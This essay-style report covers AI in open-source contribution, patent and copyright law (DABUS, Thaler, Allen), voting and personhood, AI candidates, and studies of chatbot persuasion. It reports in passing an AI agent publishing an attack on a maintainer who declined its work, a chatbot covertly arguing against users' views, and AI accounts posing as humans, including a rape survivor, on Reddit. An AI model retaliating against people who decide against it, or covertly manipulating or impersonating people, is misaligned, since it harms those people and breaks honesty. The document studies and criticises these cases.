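### A task kept for learners

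In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a proposal from an AI agent because the task was meant for human contributors. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had proposed a small change to make some of the code faster. It was responding to a request labelled "good first issue", meaning an easy job for someone new to the project. The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping, and later published an apology.

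The maintainers could have made the change themselves in less time than it took to explain it to a beginner, but they left it undone so that someone could learn how to contribute. Even if an agent had done the job perfectly, it would have taken away that opportunity. This was enough to justify the refusal before the attack on a volunteer was published, which would have been bad conduct from anyone.

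The reason for keeping beginners' tasks for learners doesn't weaken as AI improves. It also passes the substitution test, because a senior engineer who did all of those tasks in an afternoon would be just as unwelcome as an AI agent. The rule should therefore exclude everyone who isn't there to learn, not only AI. It should cover only a few easy, unimportant tasks, since it would be wrong to leave a dangerous security flaw open for a month so that a student could practise on it.

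How long matplotlib should keep reserving tasks for human beginners depends on why it wants them to learn. If the only aim is to train future maintainers, the need will shrink as AI becomes able to maintain the library. If the project also values people understanding and shaping the tools they use, it has a reason to reserve some tasks for them indefinitely.

Enforcement is awkward because a beginner can have an agent do the whole task and submit the result. Stenberg suspects that some of curl's contributors don't understand the changes their agents have written. But AI also seems to bring people in. By late November curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record, and five of the newcomers had each made at least ten contributions, according to Stenberg's newsletter of November 21, 2026. Many had at least some help from AI, which he says gives them "the help and confidence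 they need" (newsletter of December 5, 2026). A project that wants to teach people should therefore let beginners use AI but ask them to explain the change in their own words.

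## Patents and copyright

A software project can use correct code no matter who wrote it. But patents and copyrights let an owner stop other people from using a piece of work, so legislators and courts have to decide who, if anyone, should have that power when a machine did the work.

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the application. In return, the applicant must publish instructions that a skilled person could follow. The invention has to be new, useful and not obvious. The patent applies even to someone who later comes up with the same invention independently. Copyright covers the way someone expresses an idea, for example in a novel or a picture, but not the idea itself. It begins when the work exists, often lasts until 70 years after the author's death, and doesn't stop others from producing something similar without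 copying.

One justification for both rights is that they give people a reason to create and publish new work. A company that spends years developing a pump could lose its money if rivals copied the pump at once, and without a patent it might keep its methods secret. The US Constitution lets Congress grant these rights to "promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts". The other justification is that people deserve credit for what they make and some control over it. European patent law gives inventors a right to be named even when their employer owns the patent.

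These justifications lead to different conclusions when no human conceived the work. Software doesn't need an incentive, but the people who pay to build it, run it and test its results might. The incentive argument could therefore support a patent with no human inventor, if the patent produced enough innovation or disclosure to justify the monopoly. The recognition argument does not support such a patent, because there is no human achievement to honour, and it also counts against naming the software's owner as the inventor.

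### The DABUS applications

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, built an AI system called DABUS and says that it made two inventions by itself. One is a food container with a bumpy, fractal wall that lets containers lock together. The other is a light that flashes in a pattern meant to attract attention. The Artificial Inventor Project, the legal campaign behind the patent applications, first filed them in Britain in 2018. After a preliminary examination had gone well, it named DABUS as the inventor. It eventually filed in 18 jurisdictions. Thaler claimed ownership for himself, not for DABUS. He argued that he owned its inventions because he owned the machine, as a farmer owns the calves of his cows.

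American judges rejected the application mainly because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". Sterne Kessler's *Thaler v. Vidal* explains that the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, held in 2022 that an individual is a human being. The Act refers to individuals as "himself" and "herself", never "itself", and requires each inventor to submit an oath or declaration that he or she "believes himself or herself to be the original inventor". Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022) notes that the court left open whether an AI system can believe anything. Thaler also relied on a sentence in the Act saying that how an invention was made doesn't affect whether it can be patented. The court replied that this sentence concerns obviousness, not who counts as an inventor.

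The UK Supreme Court agreed in December 2023. Britain's Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" and allows a patent to go only to the inventor or someone claiming through them, such as an employer. Thaler had no human inventor to claim through. The court also rejected the comparison with calves, because the rule that you own what your property produces covers physical things, not ideas.

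The judges said they were interpreting the Act, not deciding whether AI-generated advances should be patentable. They pointed out that nobody had investigated whether DABUS made the inventions, because the patent office had accepted Thaler's claim that it did. They also said the result "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

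Thaler then tried something close to this in Britain and at the European Patent Office (EPO), which examines applications for most of Europe. The EPO had refused to accept DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but its appeal board had added that nothing stopped a machine's owner or user from naming himself. Thaler named himself as the inventor in a new application and attached a statement headed "A machine called 'DABUS' conceived of the present invention". The statement also said he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria".

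In *T 0528/25* (2026), an EPO Board of Appeal held that Thaler's form and statement contradicted each other, so it couldn't tell whom he was naming as inventor. Thaler finally offered a form with his name and no explanation. The board refused to consider it because he could have submitted it earlier and had twice declined the examiners' invitation to file a new request.

German and Swiss judges were more accommodating. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2024 that an inventor must be human, but that even a modest contribution can be enough if it significantly influenced the overall result. Thaler's German form named him as the person who had caused DABUS to generate the invention, and the court treated the words about DABUS as legally irrelevant. The EPO found that the same German sentence made his application unclear, partly because the form he used was meant for applicants who aren't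 the sole inventor.

| Jurisdiction | DABUS as inventor | Thaler as inventor |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Refused, 2022 | Not claimed |
| United Kingdom | Refused, 2023 | Refused, 2025 |
| EPO | Refused, 2021 | Allowed in principle, but his application failed in 2026 |
| Germany | Refused, 2024 | Accepted, 2024 |
| Switzerland | Refused, 2025 | Accepted, 2025 |
| Australia | Accepted, 2021; reversed, 2022 | Not claimed |
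| South Africa | Accepted, 2021 | Not claimed |

South Africa's acceptance is weak evidence for AI inventorship, because its patent office checks the paperwork and not the merits of an invention. The Australian judge did give reasons. Morrison Foerster's *AI as a Patent Inventor* reports the judge's view that naming the AI would avoid uncertainty about which of the many people behind it should get the credit. The Swiss ruling instead avoids that uncertainty by letting a person be the inventor if they contribute substantially to the AI's processing of data, recognise the result as a patentable invention and apply for the patent, according to the Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025). Thaler's campaign counts the ruling as a granted patent, but the court only told the patent office to resume its examination.

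Japan's Intellectual Property High Court also rejected Thaler's case in January 2025. Mondaq's *Canadian Patent Appeal Board Says AI Cannot Be An Inventor* describes a Canadian refusal that June, which Thaler has appealed. Almost every authority that has considered the matter closely now agrees that DABUS can't be an inventor, but they disagree about how much a human must do to qualify as one.

### A chemist and a list of molecules

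The US patent office has changed its answer to that question. In February 2024 it told examiners to assess a person who had worked with AI roughly as if the two were joint inventors, using a test from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a case about human collaborators. Under that test, a joint inventor must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work, contribute something that matters relative to the whole invention, and do more than explain what is already well known.

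The USPTO withdrew that approach in November 2025. It now uses the *Pannu* test only to decide whether two or more people are joint inventors, because an AI system is not a person and so can't be one. For someone working alone with AI, the test is conception. The person must have formed "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand", clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could make it work without extensive research.

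Suppose a chemist wants a drug that blocks a protein involved in cancer. She gives an AI model the protein's structure, and it lists 200 molecules that might work. She picks number 37 because she suspects the others would damage the liver. She makes it by standard methods, and it works.

Under the old guidance, an examiner would have asked how much she added to what the model supplied. Setting the goal was not enough, and making the molecule by standard methods added little. Her best argument would have been that she chose the molecule. She would probably have qualified if the choice took real insight or if she had redesigned part of the molecule, but probably not if she had just taken the one with the highest score.

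The new guidance can support two answers. On a generous reading, she conceived the invention when she chose molecule 37, because she then had its exact structure and use in mind. The USPTO says that AI systems may "generate ideas" and still be tools. On this reading, she might qualify as an inventor even if she had taken the highest-scoring molecule.

On a stricter reading, she recognised a finished idea but didn't form it. The substitution test supports this reading. If a colleague had handed her the same molecule and explained what it would do, the colleague would have been the inventor, and understanding the explanation wouldn't have made her one. The USPTO also says that the same standard applies to all inventions, with or without AI. But on this reading, number 37 may have no inventor, which would leave it without a patent.

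The chemist is unlikely to face this problem at the patent office, because the USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are its true inventors. If an application names an AI system as an inventor, the USPTO rejects every claim, meaning every part of the invention the applicant wants to protect. It also won't let a US application use the earlier filing date of a foreign one that names only an AI tool, which matters because someone else may have published the invention between the two filings.

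She could still lose the patent in court, because the guidance doesn't bind judges. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026) summarised advice from the law firm Nixon Peabody in November, when judges had not yet ruled on the guidance. The firm expects companies accused of infringement to argue that no human conceived the invention. It warns that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate an entire patent, including claims that people contributed to. It advises keeping records of prompts, because a request for genes that meet stated criteria in a particular group of patients is better evidence of human conception than a request for every possible cancer treatment.

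So far, this uncertainty has affected the price of inventions more than it has produced court rulings. PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026) describes AI agents producing patentable work in drug discovery and chip design faster than patent offices can settle who owns it. In *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, Atamewan (2026) argues that buyers should treat doubt about who invented something as a separate risk. If a patent would otherwise be worth $10 million, but there is a 20% chance that a court will find no human inventor, a buyer should offer at most $8 million.

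### A picture without a human author

Thaler also tried to register copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing his AI software as its author. The Copyright Office refused in 2022, and a district court agreed in 2023, calling human authorship a "bedrock requirement of copyright". The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, on 2 March 2026. That ended his appeals, as Holland & Knight (2026) explain, but it did not mean that the Supreme Court endorsed the lower courts' reasoning.

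The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so the appeals court looked at how the Act uses the word. An author owns the copyright from the start, but a machine can't own property. The length of protection usually depends on the author's lifetime. Some rights pass to a surviving spouse and children, and transferring a copyright requires a signature. The Act lets a company count as the author of what its employees create, but the court held that a work must still be "authored in the first instance by a human being".

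Thaler also argued that this rule would discourage people from creating with AI. The judges thought Congress should decide such policy questions, and noted that the rule still allows copyright in works that people make with AI's help. Thaler argued as well that he was himself the author because he had built and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the court to consider it.

### How much control makes someone an author?

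In a January 2025 report on AI-assisted work, the Copyright Office concluded that, with the tools then generally available, prompts alone don't give a user enough control over a picture to be its author. One of its examples was a prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, so the software filled these in, and it added a human hand that wasn't in the prompt. Users can still own what they add by editing the result, arranging several results creatively, or feeding in a drawing of their own that remains visible in the output.

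Jason Allen is challenging that position in Colorado. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he made with the image generator Midjourney, won first place at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* outlines his argument that writing more than 600 prompts should count as authorship and that using Midjourney is like using a camera. The Supreme Court accepted copyright in photographs in 1884, in a case about a portrait of Oscar Wilde.

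The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) replies that Allen supplied ideas and chose his favourite result, while Midjourney produced the visual details. In the Office's view, his effort makes no difference. It would probably have registered his Photoshop edits if he had disclaimed the underlying image, but he wanted to register the whole picture. The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

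Allen's comparison with a camera has some force. A tourist who photographs a busy street doesn't decide where anyone stands, and still gets a copyright. But the tourist chooses the viewpoint and the moment, and these largely determine the picture. Someone who enters the same Midjourney prompt twice may get two quite different pictures. Over 600 prompts, Allen may have gradually gained control over the result, or he may have kept rejecting pictures until he liked one. The Office's conclusion about prompts should therefore change if image generators come to follow detailed instructions reliably.

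Chinese courts have been more willing to accept prompting as authorship. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised a man's copyright in a picture of a young woman that he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. It held that his choice of prompts and settings, and his later adjustments, reflected his own aesthetic judgement. But a court in Zhangjiagang later refused protection for pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair because their maker couldn't reproduce them or show records of a creative process.

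British law explicitly allows for works without a human author. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the "arrangements necessary" for its creation, and protection lasts 50 years. This rule fits the view of copyright as an incentive better than the view of it as recognition, because it rewards whoever organised the work without requiring any creative choices. The Act does not specify whether that person is the user, the programmer or the company that pays for the computers. In a 2006 case about a video game, the court chose the programmer over the player. It is also unclear whether a work with no human author can meet the separate requirement of originality. In late 2024 the government consulted on whether to abolish the rule.

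### The advantage of saying nothing

A rule that inventors must be human is a status rule, but it only prevents AI from being named as the inventor. An applicant can let a machine do nearly all the inventing and then name a human. CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent Office* notes that the EPO requires a clearly identified human but doesn't check whether that person devised the invention. In PhilTech Talks' *Inventorship and IP after Knowledge-Creating AI*, the speaker argues that the law keeps its formal requirement of human creation while the human contribution becomes "increasingly nominal".

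Thaler would probably have had less trouble over inventorship if he had named himself as the inventor in 2018 and not mentioned the machine. The EPO's board objected to a contradiction, not to any mention of AI, and an applicant may say that AI helped. But someone who honestly believes that the machine did the essential work can't easily say so and also claim to be the inventor. A less scrupulous applicant with the same invention can claim to be the inventor and leave out what the machine did.

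Applicants who conceal an AI's role take some risk. Lying about inventorship can be a crime in the United States and Canada, and Thaler gave this as one reason for attaching his explanation. A rival may also obtain the applicant's prompts during a lawsuit. These risks discourage lies about valuable patents more than lies about the many patents that never reach a court.

The incentives in copyright are similar. An artist who discloses AI-generated material has to disclaim it, which leaves anyone free to copy that part, while one who conceals it may get a registration for everything. The Copyright Office found out that Allen had used AI and asked him about it, but it examines about half a million applications a year and can't investigate them all. It says it has registered thousands of works made with AI, so disclosure doesn't rule out protection, but honest applicants get protection for less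 of their work.

Thaler's supporters argue that crediting a person with a machine's work is unfair to human inventors. The Northwestern Journal of Technology and Intellectual Property reports his view that it devalues the work of people who really do invent. This recognition argument counts against his rivals' position and his own fallback position. If a name on a patent is supposed to record an achievement, Germany's rule can make the record less accurate, because someone may qualify as the inventor without having had the inventive idea.

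A disclosure rule could keep the record accurate by separating credit from ownership. Applicants would state who is applying, which humans contributed and what the AI did. Disclosing the AI's role would not by itself defeat an application, so applicants would have much less reason to lie. But this would work only if the law allowed someone to own an invention that no human conceived, and it is not obvious that the law should allow this.

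### Should anyone own what AI invents?

Drugs are the best case for protection. Thaler's campaign argues that most of the cost of a new medicine comes from testing it on patients, not from discovering it. If trials cost $100 million and one drug in ten succeeds, a company needs to earn $1 billion from each success to break even. It won't earn that much if competitors can copy the drug as soon as the trials end. This is equally true if a machine found the molecule in an afternoon. Quinn (2026) fears in *The Patent Disclosure Trap* that AI could help discover new medicines while weakening the economic basis for developing them.

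Patents are only one way to pay for drug trials, though. American law already gives makers of new drugs several years in which competitors can't rely on their trial data to get approval. Legislators could extend that period for molecules without a human inventor. This would reward companies directly for running trials, and nobody would have to pretend to have conceived the molecule.

The case for protection is weaker when discovery costs little and the invention needs little testing. If a company can get a better bottle cap from a model for $50, the public gains little by offering it a 20-year monopoly as an incentive. Refusing a patent could lead the company to keep its invention secret, an option Nixon Peabody suggests owners consider when no human inventor is clear. Secrecy is useless for a bottle cap, which anyone can examine, but it is a more serious concern for a manufacturing process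 that never leaves the factory.

By making invention easier, AI could also flood patent offices with applications. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that in-house lawyers at a recent conference said experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted applications to human ones in blind tests. A flood of patents would do more harm than a flood of preprints, because a company that ignores a bad patent may face a lawsuit, whereas researchers can ignore a bad preprint. A human-inventor rule could limit the numbers if offices strictly required a person to conceive each invention, since people can conceive only so many. But as long as offices presume that the named inventor is correct, a company can put an employee's name on a thousand machine-made inventions.

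Patent offices could deal with much of the flood by updating the test for obviousness. An examiner asks whether the invention would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field, and that person now often has an AI model. The chemist has a weak claim to a monopoly on molecule number 37 if any competent laboratory could have used a common model to list molecules that block her protein and found it near the top. Her claim is much stronger if she found it only after an unusual experiment. An applicant gains nothing by hiding the AI, because the test depends on what the public would soon have had anyway, not on whether the inventor was human.

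A stricter test would be hard to apply. The examiner would have to know what models could do on the day of the application, and a newer model might give the right answer because it had been trained on the published patent. Even an old model may list a molecule in one run and omit it in the next. The test would also deny patents to people who worked without AI but whose results a machine could easily have matched. That follows from the incentive justification for patents, though it would feel unjust to someone who had spent three years on the problem.

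If the law does protect inventions without a human inventor, Thaler's rule about calves, under which a machine's owner owns its output, would give them to the wrong party. Thaler owned, built and used DABUS himself, so his case never had to separate those roles. The chemist probably rents her model from an AI company, which could claim every drug its customers found unless its contracts gave up the right. The person or firm that chose the problem and paid for the work would usually be a better owner, because it decides whether to spend more on testing. Ryan Abbott, the law professor who led Thaler's legal campaign and favours neutral legal treatment of people and AI, wants the machine named as inventor even when someone else owns the patent. That would make the record accurate, but a line on the form for what the AI did would do the same without calling it an inventor.

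## Elections and public consultations

Unlike a patent, which gives its owner power over one invention, a vote gives its holder a share of power over everyone, including the power to change patent law. Democracies follow a principle of political equality, which gives each citizen the same share however rich, clever or busy they are.

AI could also hold office, campaign, or comment in public consultations. The reasons for excluding it differ by role. Voters share power, and officeholders have to answer for how they use it. Campaigners try to persuade people who then decide for themselves, and commenters provide information that officials may reject.

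### Why anyone has a vote

Philosophers usually defend the right to vote on one of three grounds. The first is that people who have to obey the laws should have a say in them, and the second is that people whose interests the laws affect should too. The third is that members of a community are equals, and denying some of them a vote treats them as inferiors.

No country applies these grounds consistently. A tourist has to obey local laws, and a farmer across the border may lose water to a new dam, but neither can vote. Children can't vote either, though they are members of the community and will live with its laws for longer than anyone else. Countries mostly use citizenship and age to decide who can vote.

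The first ground doesn't support votes for current AI systems, because the law places duties on the people who build and use them. The second depends on whether anything can go well or badly for an AI system. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious. It adds that a person is a single subject who persists over time, which is hard to say of a swarm of agents.

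Membership may be a harder ground to rule out. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) notes that the principle that a community may favour its own members over strangers wouldn't exclude digital minds that had become part of the community, for example as advisers or personal assistants. But exclusion insults only someone who can be a victim of it, so this ground probably depends on the second.

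If current systems have no interests of their own, none of the three grounds gives them a vote. Better judgement wouldn't change that. John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for educated people in 1861, an idea modern democracies reject. An AI system that understood tax policy better than any economist would be a useful adviser, but its expertise wouldn't entitle it to a vote, just as an economist's expertise doesn't entitle them to a second one.

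### One person, one vote and 201 copies

Suppose a town elects its mayor by 5,100 votes to 4,900. If someone on the losing side could make 201 copies of herself before the next election, and each copy could vote, her side would win by one vote.

Shulman and Bostrom think that if humans could duplicate themselves, countries would change their constitutions to keep elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". One remedy they suggest is requiring people who copy themselves to share their vote with the copies. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

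In 2018, Newark, Delaware, let companies that owned property vote in a referendum, and one property manager cast 31 votes on behalf of different companies. The manager followed the rules, but the result was much like that of a Sybil attack, in which one person uses many identities to gain extra influence.

Making copies of a mind share one vote would remove the incentive to create them for an election, but it would become less fair over time. A copy who had lived her own life for twenty years would still have only a fraction of a vote. The rule also wouldn't stop a company from creating new minds instead of copying an old one. Parents keep their full vote when they have a child, but the child takes about 18 years to reach voting age and may then vote against them. The danger comes from creating voters quickly and controlling what they want, so limits on creating minds would address it more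 directly than a rule about copies.

This argument is strong against giving every AI system a vote, but much weaker against giving a vote to a single system that nobody can copy.

### The case for Emma

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an AI system called Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. She lives under laws and social rules but can't vote, own property or sign contracts of her own accord. The company that made her also stops her from expressing political views, because it wants a product that offends no one. Bradley and Saad think this plausibly wrongs her, since a rational agent with her abilities has a significant interest in having a say in the arrangements that affect her.

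No current AI system is known to resemble Emma, but this only postpones the problem. A better objection to letting her vote is that her company makes many Emmas, though limiting their combined vote could address this.

The most serious difficulty is that the company can edit Emma's mind. When she starts to believe that humans shouldn't dominate AI systems, it deletes the belief. If she could vote, the company could effectively choose how she voted. Bradley and Saad count this brainwashing as a separate wrong, and it would be perverse for the company to cite it as an excuse for denying her the vote. But other voters still have a legitimate complaint if a company can edit part of the electorate. The company should therefore stop the editing before the question of her vote is considered.

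Hoel and Aguirre distinguish powers, such as voting, from protections, such as the right not to be tortured. A country could protect Emma without letting her vote, as it does with children and foreign residents. But those who can't vote depend on others to keep their protections in place. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar arguments for privilege to justify oppressing other humans.

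If AI systems could vote and greatly outnumbered humans, ordinary democratic principles would give them control over taxes and property. A mistaken decision to give them the vote could be permanent, because they could block any attempt to reverse it. A country that wrongly withholds the vote can grant it later, though that doesn't undo the wrong. While it remains so uncertain whether AI systems have interests at all, it seems reasonable to reserve the vote for humans and reconsider if the evidence changes.

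### State bans on AI personhood

Several American states have gone further and denied AI any legal personhood. Idaho's law, the first, also covers animals and inanimate objects, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. The table shows the position in June 2026 as described in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and adds later or more exact records for three states. The record of Tennessee's enactment comes from FastDemocracy, the last recorded action in Oklahoma from LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026), and the Kentucky proposal from James (2026), *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

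| State | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Law since 2024, with a court challenge pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026; on the list for a floor vote in April |
| Ohio, South Carolina, Washington, Missouri | Bills pending in June 2026 |
| Kentucky | Proposed in September 2026 |

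Tennessee's law excludes AI from the terms "person," "human being," "life" and "natural person", according to Orrick's summary. Its sponsors pointed to chatbots on election ballots, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). But states don't need such a law to stop AI from voting, since even corporations, which are legal persons, can't vote in state or federal elections.

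Liability is a better reason. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wants to stop anyone from using AI to "claim legal standing or avoid accountability" (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee*, 2026). If a company could blame its software as a separate person, victims might have nobody to sue. A law could prevent this by making the company responsible, without taking a position on what AI is.

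Some bills take a position on AI consciousness. Ohio's declares that no AI system shall be considered conscious. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the laws or bills expires or provides for scientific review, and suggests that Oklahoma could have required legislators to renew its ban after ten years. Requiring renewal would keep the protection against blame-shifting while allowing for the possibility that the legislature is wrong about consciousness.

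### AI candidates and Albania's AI minister

Voters need to be able to question the people who govern them, remove them from office, and see them prosecuted if they commit crimes. So far, every prominent "AI candidate" has had a human who could be held to account in this way.

In 2018, Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, Japan, promising to let AI shape the city's policies. He came third with 4,013 votes. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", a chatbot that would discuss policy with residents. Endacott was the legal candidate and would have taken the seat if elected. He won 179 votes.

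Victor Miller went further that year in Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising that if he became mayor, a chatbot called VIC would make the decisions and he would carry them out. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that an AI system couldn't run for office, but local officials accepted Miller as the candidate. During the campaign, OpenAI shut down VIC for breaking the company's rules on political campaigning. Miller received 327 of roughly 11,000 votes.

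Miller's candidacy seems acceptable, because a politician may promise to follow a party, a referendum or even an unreliable adviser, and voters can reject that promise. The more practical problem, as the shutdown showed, is that a city governed by a rented chatbot would depend on a company that could change or withdraw it without asking the voters.

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system that had been a virtual assistant on a government website, as a minister who would make public contracts free of corruption. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be people, and the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and operating Diella. The opposition challenged the arrangement as unconstitutional.

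Rama was legally responsible for Diella. The title of minister could still confuse the public about whom to blame for a bad contract, and it does little to prevent corruption among the people who run the system. In December 2025 the head of the state agency that developed Diella was put under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Software could help check bids for signs of fraud without being given the title.

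### How well chatbots persuade voters

Human voters still make the decision when AI is used in campaigning, so the reason for restricting it has to be that it influences them improperly or too much. Researchers have tested this influence on a large scale.

Before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans to chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* describes how the model followed instructions to be respectful and factual, and tailored its arguments to each person over three rounds of messages. The model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by around 10 points. About a third of the initial shift lasted for weeks, according to PsyPost's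 *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a percentage point to the models' persuasive effect. Telling models to use facts and evidence worked much better, making them 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade did. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

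AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on 14,779 British adults in which models asked people to sign real petitions. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The increase came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause.

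All these participants were paid to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life by giving 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

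The secret campaign shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no ballot about a basic income of $1,500 a month, the secret campaign's effect would be about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation's would be about 21 points.

The secret persuader had few opportunities, as only a third of its users saw it mention basic income in the first five weeks. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics, but 40% of users still never saw a mention. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it was about 0.06 standard deviations for each of them, a sixth of the open conversation's effect.

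This comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately afterwards. In the 19-model study, roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect shrank by the same proportion, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14, which is still four times the effect of the secret campaign.

These results support checking the claims of campaign chatbots, especially since more persuasive chatbots seem to be less accurate. They don't support keeping AI out of campaigns altogether, because a chatbot that openly argues for a candidate resembles a skilled canvasser, and voters can end a chat more easily than a conversation at their door.

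### Fake people in political arguments

A campaign can also use AI to invent supporters. A 2026 article in *Science* warns of malicious swarms, groups of AI agents that coordinate to manipulate online discussion. Such agents could keep consistent identities for months, join real communities and make a fringe opinion look popular. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, share the concern and want agents' goals recorded so that responsibility can be traced to humans.

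Researchers linked to the University of Zurich showed how easily AI can pass as human in online discussion. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, their AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor. Users credited the AI accounts with changing someone's view more than 100 times. The moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended, and the researchers dropped plans to publish the results following an outcry.

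The Velez experiment tested one chatbot talking to one person, so it gives little reassurance about swarms of fake accounts, which work partly by misleading people about what others think. The substitution test still supports a conduct rule, because a campaign that paid a hundred people to run ten thousand false accounts would do the same damage.

### Speaking through a machine

American rules on political bots mostly cover particular kinds of deception or nuisance. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) confirmed that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need consent before using one to call a mobile phone. The law also covers recordings of real people, so it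 passes the substitution test.

Since 2019, California has banned the use of online bots to influence a vote by deceiving people about their artificial identity, unless the bots disclose what they are. The EU's AI Act requires systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious.

The main objection to a ban is that a person may use AI to express their own views. Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress who had lost much of her ability to speak to a brain disease, addressed the House in 2024 through an AI copy of her voice. A ban on AI in political speech would have prevented her from doing so. Someone who writes badly may also need a chatbot to make a good argument.

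Even a disclosure requirement can restrict speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court protected a woman's right to hand out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. She had signed some of them "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", which made her sound like a group. The case shows why a rule should concentrate on large-scale deception, such as running ten thousand false accounts.

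Bostrom and Shulman suggest that free speech may need adapting for AI systems with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws may limit billionaires. The analogy supports limits on the volume of AI speech as well as on deception. It is less helpful in the United States, where the Supreme Court allows unlimited independent spending on elections. Rules against impersonating voters would be easier to defend there than a cap on how much anyone may say with AI.

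Disclosure may also do less than its supporters hope. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) that policy messages persuaded people just as much when they knew AI had written them. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are less persuaded by a chatbot they think is politically biased. Voters might therefore benefit more from knowing who is paying for a bot than from knowing that it is a bot.

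### Asking an agent how to vote

Voters who ask a chatbot for advice give it an opportunity to influence them, which the secret persuader rarely had. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes a set of prompts that turn an ordinary chatbot into a guide for voters. The chatbot can search for information on demand and explain it at the right level, but it can also invent facts or favour one side. The toolkit relies on written instructions to reduce these risks, but they are a fairly weak safeguard against bias that comes from the model's training.

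There is less evidence about people who let an agent decide for them. Jairo Gudiño and colleagues trained language models on Brazilians' opinions about policies from the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted people's other choices better than a rule that assumed they agreed with everything their candidate proposed. Such predictions are useful for guessing what the public wants, but predicting people's choices doesn't mean they have consented to them, and people may change their minds when they have to decide.

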